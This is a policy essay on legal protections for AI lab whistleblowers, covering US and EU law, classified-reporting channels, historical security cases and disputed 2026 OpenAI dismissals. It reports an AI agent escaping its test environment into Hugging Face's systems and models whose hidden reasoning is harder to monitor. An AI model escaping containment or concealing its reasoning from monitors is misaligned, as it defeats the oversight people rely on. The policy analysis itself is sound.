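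Under the bill, a worker could report to a regulator, the attorney general, any member of Congress, or a manager. She would first complain of retaliation to the Labor Department, but could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. This deadline addresses the problem of slow investigations. The bill borrows its procedure from aviation law, under which an investigation of Boeing whistleblower John Barnett's complaint took nearly four years, according to Wilson and colleagues. A worker who won would get her job back and twice her lost pay. No contract could waive these rights or force her into private arbitration first.

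In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but recommend deleting the phrase "failure to appropriately respond," which would require a worker to prove both that a danger existed and that her employer had handled it badly. The employer could then claim that almost any response, such as a meeting or a new test, was appropriate. Federal employees face no such requirement when they report a danger.

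They also found that the bill leaves out people well placed to spot a problem. An outside evaluator who tests a lab's model under a partnership works for her own organization, so the lab is not her employer under the bill. If the lab retaliated by cutting off her access, she would probably have no claim. The bill also does not expressly forbid retaliation through a worker's immigration status. A researcher on a work visa might have to leave the country after losing her job, long before a court could reinstate her.

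As of June 2026, the bill had sat for more than a year in the Senate committee that received it on the day it was introduced, according to LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 1792*. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical language as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. The amendment would still have to be adopted. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), but the two chambers still had to agree on a final text. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), dated August 3, listed only one enacted federal law among the AI measures it followed, and that law concerns intimate images.

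The Great American AI Act, a broader House draft, also contains whistleblower protections, but Sayidali and colleagues rate them below Grassley's. The draft would suspend state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Stan reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) that a Senate draft from September would also override state AI laws.

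Overriding state law could hurt whistleblowers by accident. Section 1102.5 protects an ordinary engineer in California who reports a false safety statement, because SB 53 makes such statements illegal. If Congress cancelled that rule without replacing it with something similar, her report might no longer concern a violation of law, and section 1102.5 would then stop protecting her even though nobody had amended it.

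### When the danger breaks no law

Whistleblower laws usually list the kinds of wrongdoing that a worker may report. The lists come from past scandals, so they cover fraud, waste, pollution, unsafe aircraft and abuse of authority. If a lab trains a model that its own staff consider too dangerous, but tells the truth about it and follows every rule, it may not have committed any of the listed wrongs.

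Sayidali and colleagues describe a 2026 case in which an OpenAI model being tested for hacking ability broke out of its test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. It is unclear whether any American law would have protected an employee who foresaw the escape and warned the government, because she could have pointed only to a risk. Wilson and colleagues report that 44 states let workers sue over dismissals that violate public policy, but courts have generally required the worker to name a specific statute that her employer broke.

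In a 2024 complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission, OpenAI whistleblowers argued that a company misleads its investors when it breaks its public safety promises. Federal securities laws protect people who report such deception, and may reward them. But as Wilson and colleagues point out, the argument fails against a company that promised nothing, so workers get the least protection at the labs that have made the fewest commitments.

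Labs that work for the government are a partial exception. Two federal statutes protect contractors' employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. 10 U.S.C. 4701 covers Pentagon and NASA contractors, and 41 U.S.C. 4712 covers most others. Employees may report to Congress, an inspector general, the officials who oversee the contract, or a manager with the power to investigate. An engineer at a lab with a Pentagon contract may have more protection than one at a purely commercial lab, though a court could require the danger to have some connection with the contract.

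A statute that covers reports of danger may not cover a general prediction of harm. "Substantial and specific" suggests a harm that can be described and shown to be fairly likely. A researcher who has seen a model give working instructions for a toxin can meet that standard, but one who thinks her whole field is moving too fast to control its products probably can't. Officials would be tempted to treat her report as a policy disagreement.

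### If the evidence is classified

Under the rules on clearances and need-to-know, a worker cannot take classified information to the press, most lawyers or, in practice, California's attorney general. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a lab's federal contract, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. The Grassley bill protects only "lawful" disclosures, so it would not protect a worker who gave a classified file to a regulator with no authority to receive it.

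Workers bound by secrecy usually report a danger to an inspector general, an official inside an agency who investigates waste, fraud and abuse there. A contractor's employee can take a classified complaint about a Pentagon project to the Defense Department's inspector general through a secure channel.

Congress created a separate procedure for intelligence work in 1998, and contractors' employees may use it. The worker submits an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. If it does, the head of the agency has seven days to send it to the House and Senate intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects the concern or passes it on inaccurately, the worker may contact the committees directly, but must first notify the agency through the inspector general and follow the agency's instructions for contacting the committees securely.

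An urgent concern is, broadly, a serious or flagrant problem, abuse, violation of law or deficiency in an intelligence activity that involves classified information. The statute excludes "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters." An engineer's report that an agency's AI system fails its safety tests has a good chance of meeting the definition, but the agency can fairly call it a difference of opinion if she reports that the system works as intended and that nobody should build it.

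A worker who reports a danger could lose her clearance or her job, and different laws protect each. *Presidential Policy Directive 19*, which President Obama signed in 2012, forbids officials to take away a clearance as punishment for a protected disclosure. Congress enacted a similar rule in 2014, 50 U.S.C. 3341(j), which now covers contractors' employees. The statute protects lawful reports of a violation, gross mismanagement, waste, abuse of authority or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, made to recipients such as an inspector general or the intelligence committees.

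If an agency revokes a worker's clearance in retaliation, she can appeal within that agency, which can restore her position and pay her up to $300,000 in compensatory damages. If she loses the appeal, she can ask the intelligence community's inspector general to convene a panel of three inspectors general. The panel can only recommend a remedy, and the statute does not let her take the decision to court. Even if it did, judges would be unlikely to re-examine the merits under *Egan*.

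A worker's job may be less protected than her clearance. If a lab moved her off a project but left her clearance alone, she would need one of the two contractor statutes. Neither covers an intelligence contractor's employee when her disclosure relates to an intelligence agency's activity or to something she learned while working for one. An engineer who tests a model for the Army can therefore sue her employer after taking her complaint to the inspector general, but one who runs the same test for the National Security Agency cannot. Since 2018 another law, 50 U.S.C. 3234, has forbidden intelligence contractors to retaliate, but it leaves enforcement to the president and gives the worker no right to sue.

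In May 2026 the Senate passed S. 4631, a bill to close a different gap. It would protect contractors' employees when a federal employee orders the reprisal, according to the congressional record reproduced by congress.wiki (2026). An official who dislikes a worker's report can press the lab to retaliate, and the lab may comply to keep its contract, so the bill addresses a likely form of retaliation against AI staff. The House would also have to pass it.

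EU law does not offer a way around these limits. The EU directive does not affect national laws on classified information or member states' responsibility for their own security. The AI Act also excludes systems built exclusively for military, defense or national-security purposes, so a danger in such a system would not normally breach the act.

Britain is stricter. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, government contractors and their employees commit a crime if they make a damaging disclosure about defense or intelligence without authority. They face up to two years in prison and have no public-interest defense. In *R v Shayler* (2002), the House of Lords held that a former intelligence officer could not defend his disclosures to a newspaper as serving the public interest. The judges thought this compatible with freedom of expression because he could have reported his concerns to designated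 officials, or asked for permission to publish and challenged a refusal in court. Britain's whistleblower law does not protect a disclosure that is itself a crime. A London engineer could therefore go to prison for sending classified information about a danger to an outside regulator without authority, even if the engineer may report an unclassified danger to the same regulator.

### One false test result

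Suppose an engineer in San Francisco maintains the software that runs a frontier lab's safety tests. The lab states in a public report that a new model gave novices no significant help in planning a biological attack, but she sees from the raw results that it helped most of them.

If the results are merely confidential, she is in a fairly strong position. The lab's report is probably a false statement about catastrophic risk, which SB 53 forbids, so she can go to the attorney general under section 1102.5 without proving that she is a covered employee. The Defend Trade Secrets Act lets her attach the results in confidence. She would be worse off if the lab had published the real figures and released the model anyway. The danger she reported might then involve no violation of law, and her protection would depend on whether maintaining test software makes her responsible for managing risk.

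If the model's answers contain export-controlled technical data, the same laws protect her, but she has to be more careful about whom she tells and what she attaches. She can explain that the published figures are false without including the answers. Giving the answers to an American official in California is not an export, but sending them to the AI Office in Brussels could be, and so could showing them to a colleague or lawyer in San Francisco who counts as a foreign person. She may therefore be legally barred from asking the colleague best able to confirm her suspicion.

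If the lab ran the test for the Pentagon and an official classified the result, she can no longer report it to the state. She can still tell a cleared manager who needs to know, the officials who oversee the contract, or the Defense Department's inspector general. If the lab used the false result to get paid, she may also have a case under the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue over fraud on the government's behalf and protects them from retaliation. But she would need the government's help to handle the classified evidence.

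| The result is | Where she may take it | What protects her | Who can review a loss of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential | Managers, the state attorney general, federal agencies, her lawyer | Section 1102.5; SB 53 if she is a covered employee; trade-secret immunity | California's labor commissioner or a court, in a retaliation case |
| Export-controlled | The same, but controlled details only to recipients who may lawfully have them | The same laws, if the disclosure does not break export rules | The same, if the lab removed her; mainly the Commerce Department, if it refused a license |
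| Classified, for the Pentagon | Cleared managers, contract officials, the inspector general, members of Congress through secure channels | 10 U.S.C. 4701 for her job; 50 U.S.C. 3341(j) for her clearance | A court, if the lab removed her in retaliation; the agency and then a panel of inspectors general, if she lost her clearance |
| Classified, for an intelligence agency | Cleared managers, the inspector general, then the intelligence committees | 50 U.S.C. 3234 for her job; 50 U.S.C. 3341(j) for her clearance | Only bodies inside the executive branch |

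The facts are the same in every row except for who paid for the test and how an official marked the result, and the engineer controls neither. She may also misjudge which row applies to her. If she thinks a result is merely confidential when the Pentagon has classified it, she could lose her clearance and be prosecuted for making a report to the attorney general that the law would otherwise protect.

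### Is a confidential report enough?

Joshua Achiam objected to the "Right to Warn" letter on the grounds that disclosing a lab's confidential information can be dangerous. Narrow reporting channels address this objection because an inspector general can read all of the engineer's raw results, including the model's advice on biological weapons, without making them public. A confidential recipient can also catch a worker's mistake before her report frightens the public or wipes out a company's value.

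A covered employee could do everything right and still deliver a well-founded warning to an office that can't evaluate it or act on it. LawAI found that California's emergency office, which receives the labs' incident reports, has no clear power to make a company change its behavior. The state's attorney general has no clear mandate to step in when nobody has broken a law, and no federal agency has established authority over catastrophic AI risks. LawAI also thinks both state offices need access to specialist expertise.

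The officials who receive reports may also lack independence. An inspector general works inside the agency that commissioned the project. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the officials. A worker would reasonably consider this before risking her career by reporting to an inspector general.

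The executive branch can also stop a complaint before Congress sees it. In August 2019 the intelligence community's inspector general judged a complaint about President Trump's phone call with the president of Ukraine to be credible and urgent. The Justice Department advised that it was not an "urgent concern" because the call was not an intelligence activity, and the acting Director of National Intelligence did not forward it within the required seven days. The committees received it in late September, partly because the inspector general had told them that it existed. An engineer with a warning about a classified AI system might not find an official willing to do the same.

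Confidential channels also make inaction hard to see. Reports from covered employees are exempt from California's public records law, and the attorney general will publish only anonymous totals, starting in January 2027. There are good reasons for this, but the public may not learn whether an official investigated a warning or did nothing. Wilson and colleagues quote a survey in which one AI employee said that anonymous disclosure to journalists might be the most effective way to raise an urgent concern, but that a more structured channel would be preferable if one existed.

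The danger of disclosure lies mostly in the technical evidence, but the classified system usually also hides from the public the fact that someone has raised an alarm. As introduced, the Grassley bill does not protect workers who go public, so a worker whose report the government ignored would have to stay silent or give up the bill's protection. Gitau and colleagues would amend the bill to protect going public when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. The EU directive already provides similar protection for unclassified breaches.

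## What happened when security rules met dissenting scientists?

Secret programs have employed outspoken scientists since the first atomic bomb, and some of their cases are well documented. The table compares four cases from defense programs with two from OpenAI. These six cases can't show how often officials or companies abuse security rules, because a case usually becomes famous only when something goes badly wrong.

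| Who | The rule | What the person did | Who decided | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard, 1945 | Wartime secrecy | Petitioned the president about using the bomb | The Army | None |
| Klaus Fuchs, 1941–1950 | Official Secrets Act | Gave bomb designs to the Soviet Union | MI5 cleared him; prosecutors later charged him | A criminal court |
| J. Robert Oppenheimer, 1954 | Clearance standards on loyalty, character and associations | Advised against the hydrogen bomb; had Communist friends; lied to security officers | A three-member board, then the Atomic Energy Commission | None in court; annulled in 2022 |
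| Thomas Drake, 2002–2011 | Rules on classified documents | Complained to inspectors general and Congress, then contacted a reporter | The Justice Department | A federal judge |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Company confidentiality | Warned the board about weak security; shared a document with outsiders | OpenAI | None reported |
| Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, 2026 | Company policies on sensitive information | Disputed | OpenAI | None reported |

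### A petition through official channels

In 1939, the Hungarian-born physicist Leo Szilard helped persuade President Roosevelt to look into atomic bombs. By the summer of 1945, Germany had surrendered and Szilard was working at the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago. In a petition dated July 17, the day after the first test explosion, he and 69 colleagues asked President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them.

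He followed the rules by giving the petition to Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago work, and Compton forwarded it to the Army. General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, held it until August 1, five days before the first bomb fell. He then sent it to the War Secretary's office while Truman was still in Germany. Truman almost certainly never read it.

After the bombings, Szilard asked for permission to publish the petition. It contained no technical information, and the bomb's existence was now public. The Army classified the petition anyway and warned him that he could be fired and prosecuted if he released it. The text did not become public for more than a decade.

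Faster delivery of the petition probably wouldn't have changed Truman's mind, since a panel of senior scientists had advised in June that they saw no acceptable alternative to military use. But the general whose project Szilard was questioning also controlled how quickly the petition was delivered. The later law on reporting urgent concerns in intelligence work sets deadlines partly to prevent this kind of delay.

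### The spy whom investigators cleared

Groves distrusted Szilard. In 1942 he drafted a letter asking that Szilard be interned as an enemy alien, but the Secretary of War refused to sign it. Army agents later followed the physicist and found no spying. Meanwhile, a quiet colleague at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, was giving its secrets to the Soviet Union.

Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist and Communist who had fled to Britain in 1933. He joined the British bomb project in 1941 and promised secrecy under the Official Secrets Act. MI5, the British security service, had a German police report that he was a Communist, but gave it little weight because it came from the Nazis. When Fuchs moved to the United States in late 1943, the Americans accepted Britain's assurances about him. In June 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet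 bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet program a year or two.

The Fuchs case is the best historical argument for strict security at AI labs. One trusted scientist with broad access did more damage than any outside attacker, and tighter compartments would have limited what he could learn. The case is a weaker argument for vetting, because MI5 looked into Fuchs again after the war and left him in his job. American codebreakers exposed him in 1949 by reading old Soviet telegrams. He confessed the following January, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison, the maximum.

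Fuchs also did nothing that looked like dissent, such as circulating petitions or quarreling with his managers. Insider-threat software that scored people for disgruntlement would therefore have flagged Szilard long before it flagged Fuchs.

MI5 could have kept Fuchs out by refusing everyone with a Communist past. The same rule would have excluded the director of Los Alamos, J. Robert Oppenheimer, whose wife, brother and several friends had belonged to the party. Army security officers wanted to deny him clearance in 1943, but Groves overruled them because he thought the project couldn't succeed without Oppenheimer.

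### Oppenheimer's advice becomes evidence

After the war, Oppenheimer chaired the committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons. In October 1949 the committee recommended against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, but Truman ordered one three months later.

In December 1953 the commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance and sent him a list of allegations. Most concerned Communist associations before and during the war, but the last concerned his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. At a closed hearing in the spring of 1954, the physicist Edward Teller, the weapon's leading advocate, testified that he did not doubt Oppenheimer's loyalty but would prefer to see the country's vital interests in other hands. The board heard this policy disagreement as evidence about whether Oppenheimer was a security risk.

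The three-member board found Oppenheimer loyal and unusually discreet with secrets. Two members still voted against him, partly because they found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb "sufficiently disturbing." The commission upheld the result four to one, the day before his consulting contract was due to expire. The majority said they gave no weight to his views on the bomb and relied on his associations and his dishonesty.

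Oppenheimer did lie to security officers in 1943 about a friend's approach to him on behalf of Soviet contacts. But the commission knew this when it reviewed his file in 1947 and let him keep his clearance. By 1954, his advice had offended powerful people. When an employer tolerates an offense for years and acts on it only after the employee becomes inconvenient, there is good reason to doubt that the offense was the real motive.

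The hearing was also unfair. The FBI tapped Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers, and the commission's counsel used classified documents that those lawyers could not see. In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm annulled the decision because the commission had broken its own rules. She did not decide whether he had been a security risk.

### Official channels first, then a prosecution

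Thomas Drake became a senior executive at the National Security Agency in 2001. He believed the agency was wasting large sums on Trailblazer, a system for analyzing intercepted communications, after rejecting a cheaper design with better privacy protections. He told his superiors, the agency's inspector general and congressional staff. When several former colleagues complained to the Defense Department's inspector general in 2002, Drake supplied information for the inquiry. Its report, completed in 2004, largely supported the complaint, but the public did not see it until 2011, and then only in a heavily censored version.

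Drake later contacted a reporter at *The Baltimore Sun*. He said he gave her only unclassified information. The FBI searched his home in 2007, and in 2010 prosecutors charged him with ten felonies carrying up to 35 years in prison. They brought five of the counts under the Espionage Act, accusing him of keeping secret documents, not of giving them to anyone.

Prosecutors dropped all ten counts days before the trial in June 2011, after the judge ruled on how the government could handle classified evidence. Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor for misusing a government computer and got a year's probation and community service. The judge called the delay between the search and the indictment "unconscionable."

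The government had a legitimate interest in the documents, since an agency can't let each employee decide what is safe to keep at home. But it threatened Thomas Drake with decades in prison and then settled for probation. John Crane, a former senior official in the Defense Department inspector general's office, later alleged that colleagues there had helped expose Drake to the criminal investigators. If so, Drake became a suspect because he had cooperated with the official channel.

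A judge could make prosecutors justify their evidence against Drake in open court, but a worker at a private lab may lose her job without anyone outside the company seeing the evidence against her.

### A warning about weak security

In April 2024, OpenAI fired the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*, which cited The Information. Aschenbrenner was an ally of the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who had taken part in a failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. Company politics could therefore have played a part in Aschenbrenner's firing, though the alliance doesn't establish why the company fired him.

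He gave his own account that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In 2023 he had written an internal memo arguing that the company's security was far too weak to keep foreign spies from stealing model weights and algorithmic secrets. After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to some board members. Human resources then gave him a formal warning for doing so.

Aschenbrenner's dismissal concerned a different document, a set of ideas about safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. He said he had checked it for sensitive material first and that colleagues often shared such drafts. According to him, OpenAI objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. He also said OpenAI told him that the security memo was a major reason it fired him instead of giving him another warning. OpenAI denied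 that his security concerns led to his departure.

If his account is right, OpenAI punished him for reporting to its own board a danger that every proposal for stricter lab security treats as serious, whereas the company's account would mean it enforced an ordinary confidentiality rule that he had broken. Both could be partly true, as in Oppenheimer's case. The sharing may have been a real breach that OpenAI would have forgiven in a less troublesome employee.

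### The three dismissals of 2026

OpenAI's next well-known dismissals of safety staff came a few months after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, examine its internal records for six days. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. METR published its report in late August.

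A second argument inside the company was about monitorability, or how well people can tell what a model is doing and why. Frontier models usually write out their reasoning in text, called a chain of thought, which a monitor can read for signs of misconduct. When a model does more of its reasoning in hidden calculations, the monitor has less to read. On September 1, The Information published an article about a technique for such hidden reasoning in OpenAI's Astra models. Eight days later, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI asking why it had deployed a model that the company acknowledged was harder to monitor.

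Around October 1, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who managed programs on the safety team. The company told reporters that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). Each describes a different accusation.

Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him because of how he had communicated with METR. He got no details and nothing in writing, and a guard took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted by Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

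Balesni had been working on commitments between AI companies to keep their models monitorable. Huo quotes him as saying that, on his exit call, the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organizations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. He believes the stated reason was a pretext and that the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

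OpenAI told Wang that she had accessed an executive's email. She says that the company had given her the access for recruiting, and that when she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it but it didn't. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox mixed with her own. She says she opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes.

### The letter of October 8

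A week after the news broke, the three published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to the company bodies that oversee safety. They denied leaking the Astra story and argued that the article had damaged their efforts to get companies to limit unmonitorable designs. They wrote that the investigation into the breach was unprecedented and that OpenAI was making its policies as it went along. By their account, Korbak tried to follow those policies as they stood at the time, and Balesni checked with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before he shared them.

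Their main concern was for the colleagues they had left behind. They argued that if conduct that was normal in September can end a career in October, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is." They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors and to avoid designs that make models harder to monitor. They also asked it to say clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups.

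OpenAI responded the next day, citing a "breach of trust" and saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their dealings with an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote in an internal memo that the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns.

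Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reports that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. In a letter dated October 29, Representative Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it a reason for dismissal. They gave the company until November 13 to answer and asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

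### What can outsiders establish?

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed all three after an investigation. OpenAI has not publicly identified the information, the rules or the breaches. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. A description of a company's servers could help a thief, so the matter may have been serious. An outside investigator might also need such a description to understand how an agent escaped.

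The researchers' denials leave some room for doubt too. Even if Balesni removed sensitive details from a document before sharing it, he still shared internal material, and he decided what was sensitive, either alone or with his managers. Aschenbrenner made a similar judgment about his draft. A company may sincerely disagree with an employee's judgment, and in *Snepp* the Supreme Court was unwilling to trust a CIA author's judgment. But if Balesni's managers approved what he sent, the company would have a much weaker case for blaming him.

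The Signal chats are ambiguous as well, because disappearing messages can hide a leak but many people also use them for ordinary privacy. Once the messages are gone, neither the company nor the researcher can prove what they contained. California law generally forbids employers to ask for an employee's personal messages, except those they reasonably believe are relevant to an investigation of misconduct. During a security inquiry, a private lab can therefore ask for messages on an employee's personal phone, even though it has no power to issue a search warrant.

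Wang's case may have little to do with the other two. Opening an executive's email is a different issue from talking to an evaluator, but OpenAI addressed both in a single statement. One of the three may have broken an important rule while another did nothing wrong.

### How do courts recognize a pretext?

California employers may usually dismiss people for any reason or none, so a false explanation isn't illegal in itself. It matters when it hides a reason the law forbids, such as punishment for a protected disclosure. Lawyers call this a pretext.

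The usual federal test for unlawful motive comes from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973), a race discrimination case. The worker presents facts that suggest an unlawful motive, the employer offers a legitimate reason, and the worker then tries to prove that reason is a pretext. The last step is difficult for a lab worker because the company can cite security and keep most of the evidence to itself.

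California gives whistleblowers an easier test. Wallen Lawson, a salesman for the paint manufacturer PPG, reported to the company that his manager had told him to tint unpopular paint the wrong color so that PPG would not have to buy it back from a store. PPG later fired him, citing poor performance. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), the state supreme court held that he did not need to prove this reason false. As under SB 53, a worker has to show only that her report contributed to her dismissal, and the employer must then prove that it would have dismissed her anyway.

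Oppenheimer's case shows why the California test matters. A worker who did lie or mishandle a document may be unable to prove that the company's stated reason for punishing her is false. Under the California test, she can still win if the company would have overlooked the offense in someone who had not complained.

A company rarely admits its motive for firing someone, so judges and juries infer it from how the company behaved. The table applies their usual questions to the dismissals at OpenAI.

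| Question | What is publicly known |
|---|---|
| Did a clear rule exist beforehand? | OpenAI says its policies were clear; the researchers say it was still developing those for the breach investigation |
| Did colleagues who did the same thing keep their jobs? | Unknown |
| Did the explanation change? | The public one stayed much the same but was very general; the three report different private ones |
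| Did the dismissal closely follow a complaint? | It followed public posts about safety by a few weeks |
| Could the accused respond? | The three say the company never asked them about one rumored allegation, concerning a memo to the board |

The timing is suggestive but weak evidence that the three researchers were fired for their views. All three had posted on X in September about safety or about slowing frontier development, according to a CNBC report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). But by the researchers' own count, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition for such a slowdown, so holding that opinion can't be enough to explain three dismissals. It would be better to compare the three with other staff who talked to METR or Redwood over private channels, but only OpenAI could say how it treated them.

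A lawsuit could force the company to produce its policies and its investigation file, but the researchers might lose before a court compared their treatment with anyone else's. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by Nolan, points out that California's protection does not cover disclosures to private groups or the press. If OpenAI dismissed Korbak only because he told METR too much, the dismissal might be legal even if it was unfair. To get a court to examine the company's motives, he would probably need to show that a protected complaint, such as an internal report of a legal violation, contributed to his dismissal.

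Companies sometimes search a dismissed worker's records and find a better reason for the dismissal. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner Publishing Co.* (1995), a newspaper dismissed a secretary and learned only during her age-discrimination lawsuit that she had copied confidential financial papers. The Supreme Court let her case continue but held that such a discovery usually rules out reinstatement and ends back pay on the date of the discovery. A lab that could show a worker had leaked information would therefore owe her less, even if it learned of the leak only after firing her.

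Retaliation is harder to challenge in classified work, because courts generally may not second-guess a clearance decision. In *Rattigan v. Holder* (2012), the federal appeals court in Washington allowed a narrow exception. Wilfred Rattigan, an FBI official, said that colleagues had reported him as a security risk in retaliation for his discrimination complaints. The court held that he could sue only if they had reported information they knew to be false. He lost three years later for lack of evidence. A lab critic would probably lose too if a manager sent officials a true but trivial report about them, even if the manager acted out of spite.

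### Why work with evaluators is the hardest case

An employee assigned to help an outside evaluator has to share confidential information as part of the job, so the dispute is about how much she may share, through which channel and with whose approval. This differs from sending confidential files to a newspaper, which an employee knows the company forbids. Greenblatt worked for one of the two organizations that OpenAI had invited to investigate, so a message to him could have been official business, a private conversation between researchers, or both.

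Suppose an evaluator asks an employee why the company's monitors missed an escaping agent. A useful answer would explain what the monitors can't detect, which would also help a thief or a misbehaving model. Sending every such question to a lawyer may use up the evaluator's six days, but if the employee answers at once, she may reveal a secret that nobody authorized her to share.

The company also has an interest in what the evaluator learns, because the evaluator may publish it. If managers alone decide what METR sees, they can hide their own mistakes, much as Groves could decide when to pass on Szilard's petition. But if each employee decides, the company loses control of information that could do harm in the wrong hands. METR and Redwood helped the public understand the scale of the Hugging Face attack, which they could not have done without help from inside.

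Bullock thinks the law probably should not protect disclosures to outside safety groups. A good argument for this view is that a private group has no public mandate and an employee could choose one that shares her opinions. But the nonprofits have expertise that many government offices lack, so a researcher may have no legal protection if she takes her evidence to an evaluator who can understand it rather than an official who can't.

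Altman promised on September 12 to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees, and OpenAI says it still intends to. The evaluators will rely on staff to explain what they are looking at. Korbak's successor will have read his claim that he lost his job over such conversations. OpenAI has not linked the dismissals to its work with METR, but it also has not said publicly what Korbak did wrong, so his successor may think it safest to tell METR as little as possible.

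## Do consent and the size of the danger justify the restrictions?

Defenders of strict security at AI labs argue that workers who lose their privacy or their jobs because of it agreed to the rules. They also argue that a stolen model could do so much harm that the workers' losses matter little in comparison.

### The argument from consent

The argument from consent depends on four claims:

- Nobody has to work at a frontier lab, and the people who do are well paid and have other options.
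- They know what they are agreeing to.
- People may give up some privacy and freedom of speech in exchange for something they want more.
- The agreement affects only the people who make it.

If all four are true, the restrictions wrong nobody. Even philosophers who put individual rights first accept that people may trade them away. Robert Nozick, an American libertarian, opened *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) by declaring that there are things no person or group may do to an individual. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* explains, a boxer waives his right not to be punched in the nose by agreeing to a match. A researcher who lets her employer see her bank statements similarly waives her right to keep them private. The Supreme Court reasoned in much the same way in *Snepp*, noting that the CIA analyst had signed his secrecy agreement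 voluntarily.

### If every lab has the same rules

AI researchers can refuse a job more easily than most people. A researcher who dislikes a lab's questionnaire could join a university, a software company or a startup. But if every frontier lab asked the same questions, she couldn't work at a lab on the most capable models without answering them, and a safety researcher might have to change her research topic.

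Nozick thought that a lack of options doesn't by itself make a choice involuntary. In his example, 26 men and 26 women all want to marry, and the most sought-after people pair off first. The last man and woman have only each other left, but they still marry voluntarily because everyone before them was entitled to choose as they did. On this view, workers aren't forced to accept vetting if each lab decides for itself to require it, but they might be if a law made every lab do so.

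This view ignores how much a person loses by refusing. An engineer with savings and three other offers loses little, but one whose visa depends on her job may have to leave the country. High pay doesn't justify the restrictions for everyone either, because labs also employ receptionists and technicians, and the SL5 Task Force's draft would have them fill out the same long questionnaire as the researchers. Industry-wide rules therefore weaken consent without eliminating it, most of all for the people with the least bargaining power.

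### Rules added after hiring

A worker who accepts a job doesn't automatically accept whatever the employer adds later. Longtime staff at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, for example, had not agreed to federal background checks when they took their jobs. The Energy Department can make similar demands under its Human Reliability Program, which governs people who work with nuclear weapons and bomb-grade material. When the department adds a position to the program, the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for HRP certification* requires whoever already holds it to sign releases and waivers immediately. If she doesn't, the department must remove her from the position.

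Employers can reply that nobody could have foreseen every threat, and that anyone who stays has accepted the change. California law gives this reply some support. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the state supreme court let a telephone company cancel a job-security promise to its managers after reasonable notice, and treated those who kept working as having agreed. But a researcher may stay only because she would lose years of unvested equity by leaving, which makes it expensive to refuse a new rule.

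A lab could pay staff extra for accepting new restrictions. Nozick himself suggested in one chapter that people may sometimes cross another person's boundaries without consent if they compensate her fully. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, money can make up for a loss of welfare but does not undo the wrong of using someone without her agreement. A better test of consent is whether a worker can refuse the new restrictions, move to a less sensitive project and keep her pay and equity. If she can but stays, she has made a real choice.

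### When the government sets the terms

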